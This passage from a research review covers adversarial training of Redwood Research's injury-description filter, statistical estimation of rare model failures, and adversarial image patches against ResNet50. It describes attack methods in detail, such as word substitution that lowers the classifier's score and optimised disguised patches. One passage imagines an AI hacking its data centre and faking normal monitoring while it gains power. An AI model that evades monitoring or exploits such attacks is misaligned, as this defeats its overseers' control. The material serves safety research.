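The last expression is an average over ordinary, unfiltered snippets, which is what the test set contains. Each accepted snippet simply gets a weight of $w(x)=1/a(x)$. Dividing by the total weight gives the estimator:

$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_{\text{accepted}} w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum_{\text{accepted}} w(x)}$$

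Ziegler and colleagues write these sums over the whole test set without saying that they cover only accepted snippets. Taken literally, the formula would also count injuries that the filter caught.

The weights can change the estimate a lot. In a small example, prompt A has an acceptance rate of 0.9 and prompt B a rate of 0.1, and the generator writes ten completions for each. The filter accepts nine from A and one from B, and the one from B is the only miss. The unweighted estimate is 1 in 10, or 10%. With weights, A's nine completions count for $9 \times 1/0.9 = 10$ and B's one counts for $1/0.1 = 10$, so the estimate is 10/20, or 50%. The weighted estimate is better if users send the two prompts equally often, because the only accepted completion from B describes an injury.

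The team estimated the acceptance probabilities by generating 100 more completions for each prompt. The table shows failures per 100,000 outputs. Its plain estimates follow from the figures above, and its weighted estimates come from the paper.

| Classifier's training data | Plain estimate | Weighted estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
| + unaided writing | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
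| + paraphrases | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

Without a filter, about one sentence in 40 introduces an injury. The estimated rate falls to about one in 33,000 with the first classifier, which had no adversarial training, and about one in 45,000 with the last. With either classifier, an estimated 99.99% or more of sentences introduce no injury.

The intervals are less reliable than they look. The team computed them by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the prompts at random with replacement many times and recalculating the estimate each time. When the sample contains two misses, about one redraw in seven includes neither, so the interval reaches zero even though the system does sometimes fail. The upper end is even less reliable, because no redraw can include a miss that the original sample lacked. Weights ranged from 1 to 100 and add up to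 roughly the size of the test set, so one more miss on a prompt with weight 100 would have raised an estimate of 2 or 3 per 100,000 by about 100. Ziegler and colleagues think they probably overlooked a few misses with high weights, and that the true failure rate could be substantially higher than their estimate.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

For more precise measurements, Ziegler and colleagues suggest borrowing from adaptive multilevel splitting, a method that estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It needs a known distribution of inputs and a score $s(x)$ that shows how close an input comes to causing a failure, where $s(x)\ge 0$ means that it does cause one. The method then works as follows:

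1. Draw a large number of inputs, say 10,000, and score them.
2. Set the first level $L_1$ at the score that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy around at random in many small steps, refusing any step that takes it below $L_1$. This gives a fresh sample of inputs that score above the level.
5. Repeat with a higher level each time until the level reaches zero.

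The probability of failure is the product of the shares that survived:

$$P\big(s(X)\ge 0\big)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s(X)\ge L_k \,\big|\, s(X)\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

If a tenth of the inputs survive each stage, the method reaches a failure rate of one in a billion after nine stages. If no failure exists, it would keep raising the level forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the running product of the surviving fractions falls below a chosen minimum, and report a failure rate of zero.

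One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 500 properties that other software had already checked exactly. The network could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs per property missed the eight rarest violations. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and about three minutes with plain sampling. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever the failure was common enough for plain sampling to measure it.

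The estimates are unbiased only if step 4 produces a perfect fresh sample, and images with more pixels needed more steps to come close. Webb and colleagues also warn that the method may be the wrong choice against a capable adversary, because an attacker needs only one failure, which may lie in a region so improbable that the method rounds its probability to zero.

The injury filter doesn't fit the recipe well. The score would have to measure how close a snippet is to describing an injury and getting past the filter, but no program can confirm that a snippet describes an injury. Redwood's automated attacker has the same problem. Step 4 is also a problem, because text can't be changed in the small steps that work for pixels.

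### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) avoided the labelling problem by choosing an event that a program can check. Wu and Hilton fed strings of random tokens to small language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular token was the model's top prediction. They established the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

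Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more likely, and correct for this by weighting each hit by how much less likely the input is under the real distribution $p$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output, $t$ is the target token, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the search makes an input a thousand times more likely than it really is, a hit on that input counts for a thousandth. (Redwood's weights similarly correct for the difference between the test set and the deployed system.) One method uses gradients to choose a $q$ that favours tokens that raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through the space of inputs, changing one token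 at a time, and chooses replacements in the same way as a known attack on language models.

These methods have to find inputs that trigger the output, so they can fail whenever red-teaming would. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, which doesn't require finding such an input. They recorded the activations just before the output for 65,536 inputs and split each into two uncorrelated parts. They treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which gave about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

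Importance sampling gave better estimates, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation, partly because it is sometimes possible to estimate an output's probability without finding an input that produces it. For example, nobody can find an input that produces a given SHA-256 hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability. Wu and Hilton also point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate consists of the failures the search found. Lowering an extrapolated estimate could reduce failures that no search had found.

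Their comparison depends on how they scored the methods. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, the penalty is

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton passed each method's results through a fitted curve before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They propose a penalty that stays finite for an estimate of zero and can be adjusted to set how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

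They also applied multilevel splitting to activations, where small steps are meaningful. On Wu and Hilton's models and inputs, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting gave estimates that were closer to the true values on average, but their accuracy varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better. For a classifier whose misses are catastrophic, overestimating the failure rate is probably safer than underestimating it.

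Splitting is also approximate, because it draws activations from a fitted distribution and some of them may not correspond to any possible text. The benchmark is itself imprecise at one in a billion, where the "true" probability is estimated from about four expected hits and so has a standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu used the same small models and random tokens, and say that nobody has tested whether the results hold for modern models. They mention more realistic work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. Angell and colleagues steer the model's activations to make harmful answers more common and then reweight the answers, which takes far fewer samples than simply repeating the query.

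### Forecasting from the worst queries so far

A developer who has tested 1,000 queries may want to know what will happen over 100,000. A language model's answers to the same query vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that was refused every time in testing may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for every test query and study how the largest value grows as the number of queries increases.

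If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, Jones and colleagues find that $-\ln Q(n)$ roughly follows a power law in $n$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $-\ln Q$ is 20 for the worst query in 100 and 10 for the worst in 1,000, so that it halves with each tenfold increase in $n$. It would then be 5 for the worst query in 10,000 and 2.5 for the worst in 100,000. The four corresponding probabilities are about 2 in a billion, 0.005%, 0.7% and 8%. A test of 1,000 queries would therefore reveal the trend even though the highest probability in it was only about 0.005%. Jones and colleagues fit the power law to the ten highest values in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect this shape in the tail.

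They tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, the forecasts were right three times in four about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

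The injury filter gives a snippet the same score every time, so a snippet has no elicitation probability. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the filtered generator responds with a completion containing an injury, and measuring it would require people to label many completions for each prompt. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. Jones and colleagues think past usage may often be a good enough guide, but they did not test what happens when attackers change their queries in response to the model.

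## What adversarial training changed in the injury filter and what it left

On ordinary text, all four versions of Redwood's filter missed too few injuries for anyone to tell which was best. The differences were clearer when contractors attacked the filter. They took twice as long to find a new miss in the last version, which was trained on all three rounds of attacks, as in the first, which was trained only on stories.

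### How long a miss took to find

The contractors used the rewriting tool from the last round of training, this time on injurious snippets from a test set of ordinary prompts completed by the generator. Each contractor attacked one version of the filter a day, in a random order, without knowing which version it was. The test ran for 14 days so that everyone could spend at least three days on each version. The random order matters because people improve with practice, and a version that everyone attacked first would have seemed harder to fool than it was.

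Each version had its own threshold, close to 0.002, but the web page rescaled the scores so that contractors always saw a target of 0.05. They clocked in when they started work, and the page clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Other contractors then judged 84% of the 1,584 rewrites to be injurious. Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time spent on each version by the number of successful rewrites, so the averages include time on failed attempts.

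The team also ran a smaller test in which contractors attacked the first and last versions without the tool. The brackets in the second row give 95% confidence intervals.

| Minutes per successful attack | First version | Last version | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 | 26 | 2 times as long |
| Without the tool | 20 [16–24] | 44 [31–67] | 2.2 times as long [1.5–3.5] |

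Training on attacks therefore had about the same effect whether or not the attacker had the tool. The tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast against the first version of the filter and 1.7 times as fast against the last. In its September 2022 post, Redwood Research rounds this up to twice as fast. Ziegler and colleagues mention an informal experiment in which the tool increased the rate of successful attacks tenfold, but the timed tests don't support a gain of that size, at least for the kind of misses contractors were finding.

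The tool cancelled most of the gain from training. An attacker with the tool needed 26 minutes against the last version, slightly longer than the 20 minutes an attacker without it needed against the first version.

Versions trained on the earlier attacks (unaided writing and paraphrases) but not on tool-assisted rewrites were also harder to fool with the tool than the first version was. Ziegler and colleagues infer that the different attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses.

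These results fall far short of the original goal. When Redwood Research announced the project, it wanted a classifier so good that nobody could find prompts on which the filtered generator had a noticeable chance of writing an injury. The timed test was harsher, because attackers could write the completion as well as the prompt, but contractors with the tool got an injury past the last version in less than half an hour on average, and those without it needed about three quarters of an hour. Repeating the process might help, since doubling the attack time ten times would raise it from 13 minutes to about 220 hours. But Redwood's results cover only one doubling, and later ones might take much more work.

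A low average failure rate is weak evidence of resistance to attack. On ordinary stories, the first version let through roughly one injury in 33,000 outputs, but a contractor with the tool could produce a miss in less than 15 minutes.

### Whether retraining had opened new holes

A filter can take longer to attack without having fewer weaknesses if retraining fixes some and introduces others that attackers need time to find. To check for this, Ziegler and colleagues made a separate test set from the successful rewrites against each version of the filter and ran all four versions on each set. The tool accepted only rewrites that the targeted version missed, so every version has a miss rate of 100% on its own set, and the useful comparisons are on the sets made against other versions.

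Later versions of the injury filter missed fewer injuries in rewrites meant to fool it. The last version held up well against rewrites that had fooled the earlier ones, but rewrites that fooled the last version worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. If retraining had introduced new weaknesses, the earlier versions should have caught many of these rewrites, so most of the last version's known weaknesses had probably been there from the start.

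This evidence covers only the weaknesses that the contractors looked for, and they all used the same tool and a handful of strategies. It also consists entirely of miss rates, so a version that flagged anything that looked rewritten, whether or not it contained an injury, would score just as well. Attacks on the last version might work on all of them simply because these rewrites described injuries so vaguely that any filter would have difficulty detecting them.

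### How bad the misses were

A researcher on the team rated ten rewrites made against each version of the filter, without knowing which version each one had fooled. The scale ran from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity). Average ratings were somewhat lower for versions with more adversarial training.

Ziegler and colleagues also published the highest-rated rewrite for the first and last versions of the filter. In the one that fooled the first version, a character insists that he is fine and asks what is wrong with his hand, and somebody answers, "It's your only one!" In the prompt for the one that fooled the last version, a woman jumps to her death and sees her mother in the afterlife. The completion adds that her father is there too, smiling at her, which counts as an injury because it implies that he has also died.

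Forty snippets and one person's opinion are weak evidence. The ratings also combined the severity of an injury with the likelihood that it happened, so a low rating could mean a bruise or a death only implied in the text. If the trend is real, though, the doubled attack time understates the improvement, because contractors took twice as long and found milder examples.

The labelling may have hidden some of that difference. The team had removed the "Unsure" option to match the ordinary test set, so labellers of the adversarial test set had to answer "Yes" or "No". Ziegler and colleagues say that many borderline rewrites therefore got a "Yes", and each of those counted as a successful attack. If "Yes" had required a clear injury, all the attack times would have been longer, and those for the last version might have increased the most.

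### A plain death that the filter missed

Researchers on the team used the same tool and found much worse failures than the contractors did. After about an hour of attempts, one of them found a completion in which a character suggests camouflaged ships, disguised pilots and occasional espionage before his heart explodes and he dies instantly.

After the paper came out, a member of the team made another injurious snippet that the filter missed, in about 40 minutes. The snippet follows a quiet conversation about a garden and begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The dying man then snaps out advice that includes patrol vehicles, nighttime spying and stronger defence. The filter gave the snippet a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below even the strict thresholds.

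The attacker reached that score by repeatedly going over the list and replacing many of its words with whatever lowered the score most. Redwood Research says this would have taken far more work without the tool, and guesses that the tool saves much more time on severe examples than on the weak ones in the timed test, though nobody measured this. The death is stated first, in plain words, but the long harmless list after it probably outweighed it in the score.

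Forty minutes is not much longer than the 26 minutes contractors averaged to find less severe failures. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the forty minutes comes from a single attack by somebody who knew the project well. But adversarial training had clearly not eliminated severe failures, and a determined attacker did not need long to find one. Ziegler and colleagues say that the researchers used different heuristics from the contractors, so testing with only one group of attackers can be misleading.

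### The team's second assessment

Redwood Research announced its results in May 2022. In the September post, it said the announcement's tone had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved, and it added a notice to the original. Ziegler had already told Filan in August that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's early hopes of many more nines of reliability.

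The post says that adversarial training neither reduced random failures nor eliminated severe ones. The exploding eyes are good evidence that severe failures remained. Each version missed two or three injuries in the ordinary test set, so the data show only that nobody detected a reduction in random failures, not that there was none. Ziegler told Filan that the lack of improvement there was not very surprising in hindsight. The attacks look quite different from ordinary stories, so training on them need not help with ordinary ones.

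Redwood Research also warns against reading the project as proof that adversarial training can't work. The team thought it had made enough poor choices during training to explain the outcome.

The team had kept some tool-assisted rewrites out of the training data as a validation set for choosing between trained models. In a follow-up measurement, the filter classified more than 99% of these rewrites as harmless at a threshold of 0.5.

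Ziegler and colleagues report that 67% of the validation rewrites and 62% of the training rewrites were injurious, while Redwood Research's post gives 79% for the training rewrites. The 79% figure may include snippets that labellers marked "Unsure", which the team treated as injurious in training, but that is a guess.

At the strict thresholds the team used, versions trained on a given kind of attack missed very few validation examples of that kind. (A bug had let 15 rewrites based on validation snippets into the training data, too few to matter.) Most injurious rewrites probably scored between 0.002 and 0.5. The filter had learned to score them high enough to reject, but almost never high enough to rate injury as more likely than not.

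On ordinary text, an early version of the classifier had given scores that were too high. Redwood Research described them as "extremely uncalibrated" because a score of 10% corresponded to a much lower actual chance of injury. On the rewrites the scores were too low, since most rewrites scoring below 50% did contain injuries. The strict threshold made up for this, but only because a story generator can tolerate discarding so much harmless text.

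### Why training did not achieve more

Redwood Research calls its explanations "informed speculation". Each starts from an observation, but the team never tested whether the proposed cause was responsible.

One explanation is that the filter was too small. The post says that models of this size weren't capable enough to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples, and cites the low validation scores as evidence. But nobody trained a larger filter on the same data to see whether it would do better. The post describes the problem as a failure to fit the adversarial data. The validation scores don't quite establish that, because they come from rewrites the filter hadn't trained on, and a filter that had memorised every training example might score just as low on new ones.

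The training schedule is another possible cause. The filter made only one pass through its training data, which included each harmless snippet once and each injurious one at most about five times. Too little repetition was probably not the full explanation, though, because the team had already repeated the human-written attacks several times and found almost no benefit.

Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better, but they thought the situation would stay qualitatively the same because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand. A test of this would measure how long an attacker needs to find a new example against a larger model. Catching the exploding eyes would not be enough, since the attacker built that example against the filter in this study.

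A second explanation is that the contractors' instructions steered them towards borderline injuries. In the example that Redwood Research calls typical, a woman has just clumsily slit someone's throat, and a companion remarks on how hard she made it look. In the completion, she replies that the companion made it look easy the day before. The only new injury is another cut throat, which the reader has to infer.

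The published examples and the severity ratings both support the claim that most rewrites were borderline. The claim that severe training examples would have prevented severe failures is a conjecture. Redwood Research says the filter unsurprisingly still failed on severe cases because it had not trained on anything like them. But the filter's original training data already contained about 17,000 injuries from stories, many of them presumably explicit. The data more likely lacked explicit injuries surrounded by text that lowers the score. Contractors could have supplied such examples if the team had rewarded them for severity. Redwood Research later listed whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones as a question to study.

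The model was retrained only once during the tool-assisted round, which may also have mattered, because contractors could keep reusing the same tactics. Surge AI offers some informal evidence that retraining forces variety. It says its writers had to find new strategies as the model received more violent examples and got better at detecting violence. But Redwood never compared frequent retraining with infrequent retraining. Computing time was probably not the main obstacle to retraining more often, since one training run took 12 hours on a single graphics processor, but people would also have had to label each new batch of attacks.

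The remaining explanation is that the filter may have learned to reject the odd style of text written with the tool, without getting better at recognising injuries. That would explain why contractors took longer, since they would have had to hide signs of rewriting as well as the injury. It would also explain why later versions did better on attacks made against earlier ones. Redwood Research suspects that this accounts for much of the measured gain.

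The test without the tool is some evidence against this. Attacks took 2.2 times as long in that test, and text that a person types from scratch shouldn't carry the tool's odd word choices. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the last version had also trained on unaided attacks and could have learned to recognize signs of those.

The low validation scores also limit how much the explanation can account for. About two-thirds of the rewrites were injurious, so a filter that could reliably detect rewrites, but had no other information about them, would do best in training by scoring each one at 0.6 or more. Since almost every rewrite scored below 0.5, the filter can have detected the style only weakly. But with a threshold of 0.002, even weak detection could be enough to reject a snippet.

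A more direct test would compare how often the filter flags injurious and harmless rewrites made with the same tool. If it flagged both equally often, it would be responding to the style.

Redwood Research thinks more rounds of training might have solved the problem. Once the filter rejected anything that looked like an attack, contractors would have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories, and training on those might have improved the filter everywhere. But if attackers can't keep up with the filter, it may learn to resist their particular methods and remain vulnerable to others. Redwood's project stopped too early to show which would happen.

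### Failures of understanding and failures that take skill

Redwood Research's last criticism is of the task itself, because the filter fails whenever it doesn't recognize that a scene involves an injury. This is a failure of capability, and even a model that used all its capability to catch injuries would sometimes fail this way. Ziegler told Filan that most AI failures at the time happened because the systems were "too dumb", and that he expected fewer such failures as systems improved.

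He is more worried about failures that only a capable system could cause. His example is a system that hacks the data centre where it runs and makes the monitoring look normal while it gains power. A system would be very unlikely to do this by accident, because it takes many correct steps in a row towards a goal its operators don't share. Redwood Research calls such cases "competent catastrophes". They may become more dangerous as systems become more capable, whereas misunderstandings should become rarer.

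The distinction affects what researchers can learn from an improvement. A larger injury filter would probably have missed fewer disguised injuries, but this would mainly have shown that larger models understand stories better. It would have provided little evidence about alignment, which concerns whether a system is trying to do what its operators want. When a failure requires skill, greater capability doesn't automatically reduce it, so a lower failure rate is better evidence that the training worked.

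Redwood Research also thinks that catastrophes that require competence should be easier to train away than failures of understanding. A filter can't catch a euphemism it doesn't understand, however strongly training rewards it for doing so, but a system that can deceive its operators could avoid the catastrophe by not deceiving them. Redwood's post calls this one of the core reasons for optimism about alignment. The argument depends on training that gives the system the right incentives, which is difficult if the system has learned to behave well only while it is being watched.

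To study failures of this kind with stories, the post suggests counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself to avoid them, with no separate filter. A very weak generator would almost never write a vivid injury by chance. One that did would have to know something about how people describe injuries, so it should be able to learn to leave them out. The team had not tried this but thought it would be interesting to see whether this reasoning held in practice. In the interview, Ziegler doubted that a narrower definition of injury would be enough, because the failures would still not have to be coherent or deliberate.

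This reasoning applies better to a system that acts than to a classifier that checks its actions. A monitor could miss a skilled break-in because it doesn't understand what it sees, and a car's vision system that overlooks a pedestrian has no hidden aim. Failures of understanding remain the main concern for such classifiers, and the injury filter resembles these classifiers more closely than Redwood's criticism of its own task might suggest.

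After the project, the team turned to simpler tasks in which a program could recognise every failure. Ziegler had defended human judgement as more realistic, but the simpler tasks let the team test attacks and training methods much faster, and it hoped to return to harder tasks later. He also told Filan that Redwood's interpretability team, which studies what networks compute internally, had begun examining some small adversarially trained models. Its findings had already inspired a few attacks, though he called the results very preliminary.

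## Synthesising image patches that show what misleads a classifier

When a contractor got a passage describing an injury past Redwood's filter, anyone could read it and guess why the filter had missed it. Attacks on image classifiers are usually much harder to learn from. An attacker can compute a tiny change to every pixel that makes a classifier label a bee as a fly, but if you exaggerate the change until it is visible, it looks like noise or a faint texture. The developer learns that the classifier can fail, but not which ordinary pictures might cause the same failure.

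In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for attacks that a person could describe in words. They were inspired by the ringlet butterfly, whose eye-like wing spots startle predators. The spots work on many predators and against many backgrounds, and they are easy to describe. The artificial equivalent is a feature-level adversary, a synthesised image region that people can recognise and that makes a classifier choose a wrong class.

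### Editing a picture inside the generator

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Its early layers determine the rough content and its later layers fill in the detail. Changing the activations partway through therefore changes whole shapes, colours and textures, whereas an ordinary attack changes each pixel separately.

Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They attacked ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with full access to its parameters. A patch attack works like this:

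1. Choose a wrong class, called the target, and have the generator produce a square picture, the patch.
2. Paste the patch at a random place in a photograph, where it covers a sixteenth of the image. Apply random changes of colour, blur, noise, rotation and perspective, to imitate different viewing conditions.
3. Run the classifier on the result and measure how far its answer is from the target.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the generator's internal activations so that the patch comes closer to producing the target.
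5. Repeat with other photographs, places and distortions.

As a formula, the attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \underset{x\sim\mathcal{X},\;t\sim\mathcal{T},\;l\sim\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\,L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

- $\delta$ is the change to the generator's activations, and the only thing the attacker controls.
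- $x$ is a source photograph, $t$ a distortion and $l$ a location, all drawn at random.
- $A$ produces the finished image with the patch in it, and $C$ is the classifier under attack.
- $L_{\text{x-ent}}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class $y_{\text{targ}}$, which falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target.
- $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a regulariser, an extra penalty on patches with unwanted properties.

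In Mądry's min-max formula, the attacker finds the worst small change to one photograph. A patch, by contrast, has to work on average across many photographs, positions and distortions, so it can't depend on the peculiarities of one image. The patch can be as visible as the attacker likes, but the area it covers is limited.

Casper and colleagues also tried two variants. In the first, a region attack, they changed the activations for one part of a generated picture, so the altered feature was part of the scene. In the second, they cut out the pixels that a region attack had changed most and used that irregular shape as a patch on other photographs. The plain square patches generally worked best.

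### Keeping the patch from looking like the target

The easiest way to get the answer "fly" might be to draw a fly. That would tell a developer nothing, so Casper and colleagues added terms to the regulariser that push the patch towards looking like something else:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(a)=\lambda_1 TV(a)+\lambda_2 L_{\text{logistic}}\big(D(P(a))\big)+\lambda_3 H\big(C'(P(a))\big)-\lambda_4 L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C'(P(a)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)$$

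Here $a$ is the finished image, $P(a)$ is the patch cut out of it and resized, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of one term.

The first term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it smooths the patch and suppresses the speckle that makes ordinary attacks unreadable.

The second term uses a discriminator $D$, a network trained alongside the generator to tell BigGAN's pictures from real photographs. The penalty is high if $D$ classifies the patch as fake, so this term favours realistic patches.

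The third term is the entropy of the output of a classifier $C'$, which may or may not be the one under attack. Entropy is zero if the classifier puts all its confidence in one class, and about 6.9 if it spreads its confidence evenly over 1,000 classes. Lowering the entropy makes the patch resemble one particular thing, and the training process determines what that thing is.

The last term has a minus sign, so the total penalty falls as $C'$ becomes less confident that the patch on its own belongs to the target class. Without this term, the definite thing shown in the patch could be the target itself.

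For $C'$, Casper and colleagues used classifiers adversarially trained against small pixel changes, because this made the patches easier to interpret. They call a patch "disguised" if it looks like something other than its target. The disguise is meant to help people learn which realistic features cause mistakes, not to trick them.

The disguise sometimes failed. One patch, made to produce the answer "pufferfish", clearly showed a crane, and the classifier labelled it a crane at full size. But the crane's colours and markings also resembled a pufferfish's. Casper and colleagues suggest that shrinking the patch to fit into a photograph may remove the finer, crane-like details and leave the pufferfish-like pattern more prominent. The regulariser can't prevent this because it evaluates the patch at full size. The researchers also note that people see a pufferfish in the patch much more easily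 once they know it is the target.

### How well the patches worked

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the method to see which parts mattered. One was the full method, and four others each left out one component, either the generator or one of the three disguise terms. The sixth kept the generator but had no disguise terms. The seventh had neither the generator nor the disguise terms, which made it the same as the pixel-level adversarial patch that Tom Brown and others published in 2017.

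For each version, they made patches for random target classes until they had 250 that the classifier did not label as the target class when given the patch alone. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and measured the classifier's average confidence in the target class.

The pixel-level patches were the least effective of the seven versions and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. The comparison was fairly well controlled, because they also started from a generated picture and had the same smoothness penalty and random distortions. Confidence varied a lot within every version, largely because some target classes are much harder to produce than others. Strength also traded off somewhat against disguise, and the weights in the regulariser control that balance.

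As a baseline, the team used real photographs of the target class as patches. Mean target confidence was 0.0024 for shrunken whole photographs and 0.0018 for pieces cut from the centre of photographs. Confidence spread evenly over 1,000 classes would be 0.001 for each, so a real picture of the target had almost no effect. This is reasonable, because the main object in the patched image was still something else. The synthesised patches could override the main object even though they didn't look like the target.

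The test of disguise relied on the classifier's own answer, and no group of human subjects judged the patches. Casper and colleagues approximated human judgement of realism with a second classifier, Inception-v3, measuring its confidence in whatever the patch was supposed to look like. The full method and the version without the discriminator term scored best on this measure, so the discriminator may have contributed little. The team felt that the full method gave the best disguises.

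They also tested whether the patches still fooled the classifier when printed. They made 100 new disguised patches, printed the ten with the highest mean target confidence and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The classifier had labelled all nine objects correctly without a patch. Across the 90 photographs, the mean target confidence was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318.

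That spread is wider than the standard deviation of 0.289 for confidences scattered evenly between 0 and 1, so the patches must have worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others. Casper and colleagues say the mean fell by less than half from the digital test to the physical one, which implies that even these ten patches, the best of 100, averaged below about 0.62 in the digital test. Still, a printed patch that sometimes changes a classifier's answer is a hazard for a system such as a car's vision, since an attacker could put up many and needs only one to work.

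An attacker may not need access to the classifier either. The team trained some patches against a collection of other networks and tested them on ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction made ResNet50 assign the target class a mean confidence above 0.1, which is a hundred times what an even split across all classes would give.

### Whether people see what the classifier responds to

In one of the published examples, a patch that makes ResNet50 label bees as flies contains coloured circles, while the pixel-level patch for the same pair of classes has no coherent objects. The circles may be irrelevant to the error, because the optimisation that produced the patch could use anything in the image to lower the loss. The patch may contain a faint texture or an arrangement of edges that strongly affects the classifier but that nobody would notice, so the presence of circles doesn't show that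 the classifier associates flies with coloured balls. Casper and colleagues themselves ask whether their patches work through their interpretable qualities or through "hidden motifs".

The regulariser reduces this risk but does not remove it. The smoothness term suppresses fine speckle, and random blur and noise during training destroy many delicate patterns, but a coarse enough pattern can survive all three and still mean nothing to a person. The baseline with real photographs also gives some reason for suspicion. If a real picture of a fly barely affects the classifier and a synthesised patch affects it strongly, the patch has some property that real pictures of flies lack, and that property may not be the one a person would name.

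To test an interpretation, the team replaced the synthesised patch with a photograph of a real object. In this copy-and-paste attack, pasting one natural image into another makes the classifier mislabel the result. The photograph was not optimised against the classifier, so there is no reason to expect it to share a hidden pattern with the patch. If it causes the same mistake, its visible resemblance to the patch is probably responsible.

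The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly.
2. Synthesise a number of patches for that pair, without the disguise terms.
3. Look through the patches for anything that resembles a real object.
4. Paste photographs of that object into photographs of the source class, and run the classifier.

For bees and flies, the coloured circles suggested a traffic light. The classifier labelled one photograph "bee" with 55% confidence. With a traffic light pasted in, it labelled it "fly" with 97% confidence.

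This counts as a mistake only because the classifier answered "fly", which is neither of the objects in the photograph. Either "bee" or "traffic light" would have been a reasonable label. The traffic light can't have caused the mistake just by hiding part of the bee, since that alone would not explain such high confidence in "fly".

In another attack, the patches for turning Indian elephants into African ones suggested the colour blue, and pasting a blue object into a photograph of an Indian elephant could change the classifier's answer to African elephant. To see whether a simpler method would have found the same features, the team synthesised images that made the classifier as confident as possible in each class, regardless of source class. The images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant", and the images for "fly" showed only limited signs of anything like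 a traffic light. The patches may have done better because they were optimised on photographs of the source class, and so could pick up features that matter only when a bee or an elephant is already in the picture.

The patches also pointed to associations the classifier had learned, some of which are worrying even if no one pastes a patch into an image. Patches for "barbershop" had the stripes of a barber's pole, which is a sensible association. Patches for "bikini" contained a particular type of skin, which Casper and colleagues describe as a socially harmful bias.

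### How much the traffic light proves

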